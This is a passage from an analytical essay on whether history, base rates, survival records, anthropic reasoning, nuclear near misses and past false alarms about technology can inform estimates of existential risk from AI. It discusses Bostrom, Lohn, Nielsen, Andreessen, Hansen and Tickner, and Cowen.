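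Double counting can also occur among pieces of new evidence. If two tests of the same model each find deception, multiplying the odds by 10 twice raises the probability from 4.5% to 83%. But if the second test was bound to agree with the first, the probability should stay at 32%, where it was after the first test. Likewise, someone who halves the odds after each of ten uneventful model releases will divide them by 1,024, but all ten may have been safe for the same reason, such as that none of the models was capable enough to do much harm.

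### Should ignorance be a single number?

Some critics think the whole exercise is misguided. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability hides the difference. He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three visible sides. One has a star on it and two are blank. There are at least three reasonable answers to a question about rolling a star:

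- 1/6, because only one side definitely has a star. Lohn calls this *Belief*, the strength of the evidence in favour.
- 4/6, because only two sides definitely lack one. He calls this *Plausibility*, which is whatever remains after removing the evidence against.
- 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have a star. This is an ordinary estimate of probability.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents ignorance. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% of the weight in favour of catastrophe and 75% against. Or the expert might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% in favour, 0.3% against and 99.6% assigned to ignorance. Lohn's formula for probability divides the weight in favour by the weight on both sides, so it gives 25% in each case. Plausibility adds ignorance to the weight in favour, so it is 25% in the first case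 and 99.7% in the second, a difference that could matter a great deal to a government.

A probability estimated from past inventions also doesn't show how many cases it rests on. Ten threatening inventions with no extinctions give a Jeffreys estimate of 4.5% for the chance that the next one causes extinction. A hypothetical record of 1,000 inventions with 45 extinctions would give the same estimate, although no one would survive to compile it. Ten more safe inventions would lower the first estimate to 2.4% but leave the second almost unchanged. Anyone who quotes such a probability should therefore also state the number of cases.

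Lohn's method also depends on judgment. He considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of their opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is about 3% or 4%, depending on which rule the analyst uses to combine their opinions. Lohn acknowledges that such varied results are an important shortcoming. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe. The added questions seem sensible, and they would expose some of the optimism or pessimism that a single figure conceals.

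*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and argues that no past events are similar enough to extinction from AI, so the choice of reference class comes down to intuition. By comparison, an insurer's estimates of accident risk vary by perhaps 20% depending on which set of past drivers it uses. Governments should be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear them, and an intuition expressed as a percentage is not a sufficient justification. This is a strong objection to presenting 5% as a measured probability.

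But a government still has to decide what to do, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that purely qualitative analyses are hard to use for setting risk thresholds or comparing policies. Even the method Martin and colleagues propose, which begins without ordinary probabilities, produces a single weighted estimate when someone has to choose an action.

Suppose a safety rule would reliably prevent a catastrophe, and officials value preventing it at 1,000 times the rule's cost. The rule is worth having if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.1%. All three of Freitas-Groff's estimates exceed that, so officials who accept his range do not need to choose among them. If the rule cost 20 times as much, the threshold would rise to 2%, which is between his lowest and highest estimates, and officials would have to decide how much weight to give each one. If they rejected the rule because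 the estimates were too uncertain, they would still be acting as if the risk were below 2%.

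## What can survival so far tell us about extinction risk?

Suppose people have made ten dangerous inventions and survived. If each invention carried a 1% chance of causing extinction, people had a 90% chance of surviving all ten (0.99 multiplied by itself ten times). If each carried a 5% chance, they had a 60% chance. Survival is therefore 1.5 times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. Someone who began by thinking the two risk levels equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 60%.

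That is a small shift, given how much depends on which hypothesis is true. Ten more inventions of the same kind would carry a 10% chance of extinction if the safer hypothesis is true and a 40% chance if the other is. The record would have to contain 56 dangerous inventions without an extinction to favour the safer hypothesis by 10 to 1.

The benefits of the inventions do not help us estimate how risky they were. If each one made everybody 5% richer, the survivors of all ten would be 63% richer, whether the risk was 1% or 5% each time. Two centuries of rising living standards are therefore compatible with either risk.

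### When a long record helps

Survival is much stronger evidence when the record is very long. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall applied this reasoning to natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural hazards had a 1-in-14,000 chance of wiping out the species each year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be 10%, so the risk is probably below that as well. The tighter limit of 1 in 870,000, mentioned earlier, is based on the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared.

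This method even covers natural hazards that nobody has identified, because our ancestors faced them too. It does not cover dangers our ancestors never faced, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no similar guarantee about nuclear or biological warfare. Nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. If the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war had been 1% a year, civilisation would still have had a 44% chance of surviving until now. By the same standard that puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 87,000 a year, 81 years of survival put the annual risk of such a war only below about 1 in 35.

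### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Once drawn, a ball cannot be put back. Bostrom agrees with the optimists that invention's overall effect so far has been overwhelmingly positive, but he attributes the absence of a black ball to luck rather than careful policy.

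Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Suppose instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the students it expelled would try to guess the reason. The police could not confiscate all the metal, glass and batteries in the world. A small fraction of people would want to use such a bomb, perhaps from hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened, and they would destroy many cities.

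Nobody in 1932 could have worked out from the history of invention whether nuclear bombs would be easy to make, because the answer depended on physics. The glass-and-metal recipe is only a placeholder, but people had been running currents through wires in glass bulbs for half a century by then, so they would probably have stumbled on a disaster that simple. Ordinary experience is therefore some evidence against very easy recipes, but not against ones that require unusual materials or new knowledge.

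Stated exactly, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes
- countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together
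- people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade, so it includes disasters far short of extinction. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

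The world could be vulnerable in other ways besides weapons that are easy to make. A military technology might let whichever country attacks first win almost unharmed, which would tempt even cautious governments to attack. A product might do slight damage each time someone uses it, as fossil fuels do, but the damage could add up to a catastrophe if billions of people have good reasons to use it.

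### Do defences accumulate too?

A serious objection to the urn analogy is that it ignores how some inventions make others less dangerous. Vaccines, for example, protect against some pathogens, so an invention that would have ruined one generation might do little harm to the next. If every dangerous invention carries a 1% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving 500 of them is below 1%. But if defences halve that risk after every ten such inventions, the chance of surviving them all never falls below about 82%, however many there are.

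Survival so far cannot show which of these worlds we live in. In both, each of the first ten inventions carries a 1% risk, so people are equally likely to survive them. The objection therefore refutes the idea that disaster must come eventually, but it does not show that defences will keep up. Bostrom partly agrees with the objection. He accepts that a vulnerability can close once protective technology becomes affordable, but doubts that every weapon can be defended against.

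The economist Robin Hanson also complains in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs or hacking. It is reasonable to ask for one from anyone who says that the danger is already growing. The lack of a trend is weaker evidence about sudden discoveries, because easy nuclear bombs would not have appeared in any data series before somebody invented them.

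Other critics object to the remedy even if the danger is real. Bostrom thinks full protection against inventions that let individuals kill millions would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* assumes that such inventions exist and still rejects state surveillance on that scale.

### The anthropic shadow

Only survivors can consult the historical record, so catastrophes that leave no observers are missing from it. Philosophers call this distortion an observation selection effect. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate how often such catastrophes occur.

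One of their examples concerns supervolcanoes. Suppose that each period of a planet's history has a 50% chance of an eruption, and that life survives only one eruption in ten. Of 100 such planets, 50 have an eruption in a given period, and life ends on 45 of them. That leaves 55 planets with life, of which five had an eruption. The survivors therefore see eruptions in about 1 period out of 11, while the true rate is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

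The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but denies that people should multiply their estimates by 5.5. The calculation starts from a known rate and works out what survivors would see. Real survivors have to infer the rate from what they see, including the fact that they have lasted so long.

Suppose a planet's inhabitants know that life has lasted 11 periods with exactly one eruption, and want to know whether the eruption rate is 50% or 1 in 11 per period.

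| Evidence | Rate it favours | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 1 in 11 | 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 50% | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 72 to 1 |

Thomas thinks the argument for the shadow relies on the second row and neglects the first. Together, the rows give a figure of 72 to 1, the same as for someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias 11 times and gets one head. The inhabitants can therefore treat the observed frequency as an ordinary estimate.

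Thomas also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who studies Earth from Mars, where there are no volcanoes to threaten her. If an eruption had ended life on Earth, only Jill would have been alive to notice. But both know the same history of the Earth, and a long quiet period is clearly evidence for Jill that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas sees no reason why it should be weaker evidence for Jack just because he could not have observed a fatal eruption.

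The reply is persuasive, but it assumes a disputed principle, that people should match their expectations to known chances even when the outcome affects how many observers will ever exist. Thomas expects some philosophers to disagree. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, similarly treats selection as a general problem of inference, not one specific to observers. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, study how common life is in the universe, not extinction, but they too use ordinary probability theory and all the evidence a reasoner has.

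By contrast, Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the anthropic shadow but thinks its direct effect is limited. It might shorten how long Earth stays habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which would probably still leave millions of years. Turchin worries more that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that surprisingly small human actions could set it off.

For new technologies, it matters little who is right. If survival counts fully as evidence, as Thomas argues, surviving ten dangerous inventions favours a 1% risk per invention over a 5% risk by 1.5 to 1. If selection cancels that evidence completely, the ratio is 1 to 1. Neither ratio supports much confidence that the next invention is safe.

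The low estimate of natural risk also holds in most versions of the argument. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how the estimate changes if only a species that has developed science can study its own past. In their simplest model, the upper limits on the risk rose by less than a factor of two. If species typically died out within 1,000 years, the few that developed science would have done so unusually quickly, and would look back on a short history, not one of 200,000 years. The exception is a model in which developing science always takes nearly 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

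### How close were the nuclear near misses?

People survive near misses and can describe them afterwards, so selection effects don't remove them from the historical record. In November 1962, shortly after the Cuban missile crisis, Gervase Cowell of MI6 received two calls at the British embassy in Moscow, one minute apart, each consisting of three short breaths. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, was supposed to use this code to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. But the Soviet authorities had arrested Penkovsky in October, and Cowell decided not to pass the warning on. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) includes this case and notes that during the Cuban crisis 59 of the 60 Thor missiles in Britain were ready to launch within 15 minutes.

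Historians disagree about how dangerous such incidents were. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* draws on declassified documents and interviews and concludes that the world has been lucky. *“On the brink”—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) reviews 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that the people in charge of the weapons were nearly always careful, and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear war.

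Cowell's decision fits both accounts, since it might have been a lucky guess or the sensible judgment of an officer with reason to suspect a trick. Even if he had raised the alarm, officials in London and Washington would have had to believe it and decide to attack. How close the incident came to war depends on how likely they were to do so, which nobody can observe.

As a rough illustration, treat all 49 of Tertrais's cases as separate chances of nuclear war.

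| Chance of war in each case | Chance of avoiding war in all 49 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |

The absence of war is fairly good evidence against a 5% chance of war per near miss, so a long list of near misses can support the view that most did not come very close to war. But the absence of war favours 0.1% over 1% by only 1.6 to 1. The difference matters because the total risk would have been 5% at 0.1% per near miss and 39% at 1%. To choose between these estimates, historians need to examine what else would have had to go wrong each time for war to break out.

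Near misses can also show how reliable safety measures are. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Other scientists on the project calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. But before the Castle Bravo test of 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of between four and eight megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom observes that it was lucky the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first. This one error shows that a serious team can be badly wrong about a new technology even when it has stated a margin of error, though it is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

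### Optimism that accepts the danger

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) takes the possibility of a black ball seriously and still looks for a reasonable form of optimism. He calls the danger a "recipe for ruin", a set of simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. No such recipe is known today, but Nielsen expects people to discover some eventually if institutions stay as they are. He thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would speed this up.

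Nielsen doesn't argue for this in detail, and suspects that people's views depend partly on their training, because physicists and chemists have a sense of how much may be hidden in matter and economists usually don't. That may explain the disagreement, but a physicist's intuition doesn't give economists evidence they can check.

Much of Nielsen's case comes from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, "Can We Survive Technology?", which was mainly about nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate. Von Neumann thought that useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked to separate, and that more useful technologies tend to be more destabilising. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure". He thought safety would have to come from a long series of small, correct decisions, which would require patience, flexibility and intelligence.

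Von Neumann's most hopeful answer was that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed able to survive them. This is an argument from survival, and he had already given a reason to doubt it. Earlier societies could absorb the effects of new technology by spreading over a larger area, but those effects now covered the whole Earth.

Nielsen argues that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings and on the order in which people invent things. A pathogen that would devastate one population may be harmless to another that is already immune, and a missile shield works better if it is built before many countries have long-range missiles. But some recipes might defeat any plausible defence, and then the only protection would be not to discover them.

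The record also gives grounds for hope. Over the past four centuries, technology has given individuals more power to do harm, yet violence has fallen and life has become safer. Nielsen attributes this to better cooperation and to a "safety loop". For example, after three of the first commercial jets, de Havilland Comets, crashed within a year, other manufacturers learned to build much safer aircraft. Markets respond well when harm is quick and visible and falls on the customer. When it is slow or falls on other people, as with air pollution, governments usually have to step in. Nobody could learn from an extinction afterward, so markets and governments would have to act before it happened.

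Nielsen distinguishes wise optimism from foolish optimism, which is like that of a cancer patient who stays positive by denying the diagnosis. Nielsen remains an optimist for several reasons. People who know of no solution to a problem easily conclude that none exists, which Nielsen calls a type of "hubris in pessimism". Societies have also tended to respond better to threats they expected to be worse, such as the hole in the ozone layer. And good futures depend on people who think they are possible and work for them.

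The essay ends with the physicist Richard Feynman, who had helped to build the atomic bomb. After the war, Feynman thought that people building bridges were crazy, because everything would soon be destroyed. Almost forty years later, he was glad that they had gone ahead. That survival is weak evidence that the danger was small, since even a 1% annual risk of nuclear war would have left a 67% chance of avoiding one for forty years. Even if the danger was large, a bridge was worth building unless its destruction was both nearly certain and close.

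Nielsen's optimism is closer to Crawford's prescriptive optimism than to a forecast. Nielsen thinks superintelligence might well wipe out humanity by default, even if engineers make it obey its users. Nielsen recommends working on the kinds of safety that markets do not supply, and advises against joining a company that is trying to build human-level AI unless it makes major sacrifices for such safety. In December 2024, Nielsen was not convinced that any leading company was making such sacrifices.

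## Do past false alarms discredit warnings about AI?

Optimists also point out that people have often predicted that a new technology would bring disaster, and that many of those predictions look foolish today. They conclude that the warnings about AI will look foolish too.

Andreessen (2023) made this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June, four months before his manifesto. He wrote that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off a "moral panic" in which people believe it will destroy the world, society or both. In a public debate later that month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the older examples of Socrates, who thought writing would ruin people's memories, and of people who believed train passengers could not breathe at 50 km/h. The argument remains popular. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary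 for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) calls history "a helpful guide" to times that can feel unprecedented.

Andreessen and LeCun both cited Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper clippings about fears of new things. Its stated aim is to record "the history of technophobia and moral panics", and its sponsors support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress". In an endorsement on its newsletter, the AI researcher Andrew Ng praised Pessimists Archive for documenting alarm over many beneficial innovations and wondered whether it would one day feature statements about human extinction from AI.

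Andreessen concedes that many technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. He objects to panic because it inflates concerns that may be legitimate and makes serious problems harder to confront. That is a reason to discuss AI calmly, but it does not show how dangerous AI is. His main reasons for thinking AI will not kill everyone are that it is not alive and has no goals, and neither depends on the history of panics.

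### Two base rates

How often technologies cause disasters is one base rate, and how often warnings of disaster prove wrong is another. People often merge them, but they can be very different. Suppose a society invents 1,000 technologies, with these results:

| | Someone warned of disaster | Nobody warned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused a disaster | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Caused no disaster | 85 | 895 | 980 |
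| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 2% of all technologies caused a disaster, but 15% of those that someone had warned about did. So although 85% of the warnings were false alarms, a technology that someone had warned about was 7.5 times as likely as average to cause a disaster. Anyone who dismissed the warnings because most were false would have ignored useful information.

Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical example. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 1% of healthy people. About 10 of every 11 positive results are therefore false. Even so, a positive result raises a patient's chance of having the disease from 0.1% to about 9%.

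Now suppose Andreessen is right that every important technology sets off a panic, so that people warn about all 1,000. The share of false alarms rises to 98%, and warnings no longer help us pick out the dangerous technologies. But the chance that any one of them causes a disaster is still 2%. A long history of false alarms can give us a reason to ignore the warnings about AI and return to the estimate we had before we heard them, but not to go below that estimate.

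The exception would be if people warned more often about safe technologies than about dangerous ones. This is possible, since a strange new machine attracts more attention than a harmless-seeming gas in a fridge. But to show this, an optimist would need to know how often people failed to warn about dangerous technologies, and a list of false alarms does not include those cases.

The record of past warnings matters most to people who cannot judge the arguments about AI themselves and must decide how far to trust those who give the warnings. Someone who has studied the arguments can rely less on that record, just as a doctor who has seen a tumour on a scan no longer needs to know how often the blood test is wrong.

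### The comparison with coffee

Kings once feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and coffee has become a favourite example of a needless worry. In *the doomers were right*, a blog post from October 2025, algon33 reports that LeCun compared fears of AI to fears about coffee.

The obvious reply is that one needless worry proves almost nothing, since everyone already knew that some worries turn out to be needless. If someone had picked the worry about coffee at random from all past worries, it would be slight evidence that worries tend to be needless. But someone looking for a needless worry will find one whether such worries make up 90% of the total or 10%.

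People have also worried too little about many dangers, including tobacco and leaded petrol. An optimist who uses the coffee example as a reminder that people generally panic more than they should has to show that needless panics are more common than neglected dangers, and nobody has done this convincingly.

People who warn about AI sometimes make the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good answer to anyone who is certain that superintelligence is impossible. But it does little to show that superintelligence is likely, because experts have also correctly called things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

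### Survivorship bias

A related objection concerns how the examples get onto the list. LeCun's argument seems to have this form:

1. People usually overestimate the risks of new technologies.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. So people are probably overestimating the risks of AI.

The evidence for the first step is a list of fears about writing, printing, trains and computers, all of which most people now consider safe. People who said that airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, so nobody puts airships on such a list. This is survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that passed some filter. The list supports only the claim that people overestimated the risks of technologies *that turned out to be safe*, which is true almost by definition. To apply that claim to AI, we would first have to assume that AI will turn out to be safe.

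In notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a technology and, if so, where those people appear in Pessimists Archive. To argue that today's AI panic is not the first, Andreessen also links to an article in the Archive's newsletter about the mathematician Norbert Wiener, an early critic of thinking machines. But Wiener's warning counts as a false alarm only if AI turns out well, and whether it will is the question in dispute.

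The objection applies only to a selected list of warnings. If a historian collected every public warning about new technologies, including the correct ones, and found that 90% were wrong, we could infer without circularity that a new warning was probably wrong too, provided we knew nothing else about it. The optimist's argument is therefore reasonable in form, but it lacks the complete record of warnings it needs.

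Critics of technology also choose their examples selectively. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 sequel, acknowledge that in every case in the first volume, people gave early warnings and nobody took preventive action. A reader who knew only that volume would conclude that warnings are always right.

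### Fears that partly came true

*The doomers were right* accepts the optimists' examples but disputes that the fears were false. Coffee houses helped revolutionaries to organise, machines put textile workers out of work, and books made people less able to recite long poems from memory. algon33 thinks television and the internet damaged people's ability to read complex works.

Of these examples, the textile workers are a clear case, but the essay gives no evidence about television and reading. Whether a fear proved correct also depends on its wording. A newspaper of the time might have printed that power looms would ruin hand weavers, which was true, or that they would leave most people permanently without work, which was false.

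Values matter here too. In algon33's view, the benefits of these changes were worth the harms, but someone who thought reciting poetry was central to a good life might disagree.

The essay gives good reason not to treat old fears as simply absurd, but it offers less support for fears of extinction. By algon33's own account, the changes were less destructive than people had predicted, and the benefits were perhaps greater. If people who raise alarms tend to be right about the kind of harm but exaggerate its size, we should take seriously their warnings that AI will eliminate jobs or spread false information, but be more doubtful of their warnings that it will kill everyone.

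### Attempts to count false alarms

Hansen and Tickner come closest to a systematic check of alleged false alarms. Under the precautionary principle, governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Critics often say this leads governments to regulate harmless things, and Hansen and Tickner wanted to test that complaint. The editors of the 2001 volume had asked industry representatives for examples but received none they considered suitable.

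Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of books by critics of regulation.

They then applied a definition from an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). A case counted as a "regulatory false positive" only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization where these existed, then national reviews, then published research.

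| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that regulators did not act on | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required a warning label on saccharin in 1977 because the sweetener caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it did not have this effect in people. Only one of the other three false positives, American regulators' reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, was a warning about technology. The other two were a vaccination campaign against swine flu and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

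Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases are warnings that had been accused of being false. Their finding that 4 of the 88, or about 5%, were false alarms therefore shows how often such accusations met a strict standard, not how often warnings are false. BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* went beyond this finding when it reported that early alarms from scientists about new technologies "are rarely false". Hansen and Tickner also go beyond their data when they conclude that false positives are far rarer than neglected dangers, because they did not count neglected dangers in the same way.

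The 5% figure also depends on how the study defined a false positive. It did not count the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but the claim was clearly a false alarm and belongs in a base rate of warnings. If all 11 alarms that regulators ignored were false, the total would rise to 15, or 17%. If all 32 unsettled cases were also false, it would rise to 47, or 53%.

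The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox raised a more basic problem in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He argued that the researchers had called many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they had, for example, treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. The 28 risks they classed as real include monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer that the US Food and Drug Administration considers safe. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

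These criticisms don't undermine the study's most useful finding, that lists of false alarms can include correct warnings. Critics of regulation had listed acid rain, global warming, asbestos in schools and the destruction of the ozone layer as false alarms. Anyone who uses past fears as evidence should therefore check how each one turned out.

A smaller study by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University comes closer to a fair sample of warnings. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how Mazur took 31 public controversies about health and technology between 1948 and 1971 from a list the researcher Edward Lawless published in 1977. He then judged them using another generation of research. Eighteen of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid.

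With only 31 cases, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 41% to 74%, and warnings that never became controversial might have a different record. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that nearly all warnings are false.

Mazur also found that warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from government officials or campaigners. Warnings that journalists or their sources had pushed unusually hard were about as likely to be true as the rest. This counts against Andreessen's approach, because if hype is unrelated to truth, "hysterical" coverage of AI is not a sign that the danger is imaginary.

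Both studies concern hazards to health and the environment, such as pesticides, food additives and drugs. Scientists can often test these on animals or compare exposed and unexposed people. None of the cases resembles a warning that a technology will escape human control.

### When prevention hides a correct warning

A correct warning can look false if people act on it. In July 2022, the American commentator Matt Walsh asked on Twitter why everyone had suddenly stopped talking about the hole in the ozone layer after years of telling people to panic (Bossinakis, 2022, *Skeptic Gets Demolished For Asking Why The World 'Suddenly' Stopped Caring*). In *No, the hole in the ozone layer has not repaired itself*, Haag (2023) examined social media posts that called the issue a hoax.

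Alarm about the ozone layer faded because people had dealt with much of the problem. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), the atmospheric chemist gives much of the credit to consumers in the United States and a few other countries, whose choices pushed companies to look for substitutes for CFCs. Governments then agreed to phase the chemicals out. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Whatever Happened to the Hole in the Ozone Layer?* (2025), global emissions of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.6 million tons in 1987 to nearly zero. A historian who checked only whether the predicted disaster had happened would wrongly count the ozone warning as a false alarm.

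But anyone whose prediction failed can also use "we prevented it" as an excuse. The swine flu case suggests how to test that claim. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, from a flu virus similar to the one that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million Americans received the vaccine before officials suspended the campaign over a possible link to a rare nerve disease.

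No swine flu epidemic followed the vaccination campaign. Vaccination cannot explain this, because Hansen and Tickner report that swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter, and most of the world was not part of the campaign. Damage to the ozone layer, by contrast, did appear, and the hole stopped growing only after countries cut their use of CFCs. So a person who credits prevention should be able to show that the danger had begun to appear, or that it appeared where nobody took precautions.

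This test will be hard to apply to AI. If companies spend heavily on safety and no catastrophe happens, one side will say the precautions worked and the other will say they were unnecessary. Both sides would learn more from cases where a company skipped a precaution and nothing went wrong, or where a safeguard stopped a system that was already causing harm.

### What a fair study would need

A fair study would select warnings without regard to how they turned out. Researchers could collect every warning about a new technology published in certain newspapers and scientific journals in years such as 1900, 1930 and 1960, then check what happened. They would need a deadline after which an unfulfilled prediction counted as false, and a rule for classifying cases in which people took preventive action. They would also need to include technologies that nobody warned about. Without those, they could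 calculate how many warnings were false, but not whether technologies that drew warnings were more likely to prove dangerous.

Anyone who studies past warnings should record who gave each one, because Mazur's results suggest that the source matters. They should also record how specific it was. "CFCs will destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere" named a cause and an effect that scientists could measure, whereas "coffee houses will ruin society" could mean almost anything. Andreessen asks what would falsify the belief that AI will kill everyone, and how we would know that we were entering a danger zone. Those are fair questions, and a warning that came with good answers would deserve more weight.

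Finally, they should grade warnings by severity. The political scientist John Mueller (2026) concentrates on the most extreme kind. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* compares today's fears about AI with earlier predictions of doom. After the First World War, with its poison gas, a British prime minister and others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war.

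These are better comparisons for AI than coffee, and they show that eminent people can be far too confident about catastrophe. But Morgenthau presented war as inevitable, while the warning about AI that Mueller cites gives a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade. Even if ten independent warnings had each correctly given a 10% chance, there would be a 35% chance that none came true.

The historian Rutger Bregman uses track records to reach the opposite conclusion. *Yes, you should panic about AI* (Bregman, 2026) contrasts experts who dismissed AI as hype, and were wrong for a decade, with a small group whose seemingly insane predictions were right. That is a good reason to listen to the second group about how capable AI will become. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, which has not happened, so none of them has yet had the chance to be proved right about it. Bregman's contrast also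 leaves out people like Andreessen, who expect AI to be enormously powerful but safe.

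## Is AI the kind of technology the record describes?

In March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's release, the economist Tyler Cowen compared AI to the printing press in a post called *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. The Free Press later republished it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen, who had helped to name progress studies, thinks nobody today can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody in Gutenberg's time really knew what printing would bring. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Even so, he says, anyone replaying history would take the printing press "in a heartbeat".

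Cowen recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario for AI, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also suspects that long arguments about the future tend to end in catastrophe because it is easier to describe how things might go wrong than how they might go well. That is a fair reason to give less weight to an elaborate story of catastrophe, though we can't tell from it how much less.

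The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had moved from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship, 100 miles long, on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but it would be silly to conclude that the ship was harmless. It would be just as silly to list a hundred possibilities, such as the aliens wanting uranium or converts to their religion, and give "they kill us all" a 1% chance because it is one of the hundred. That estimate depends on how many possibilities are listed, so adding another hundred would halve it.

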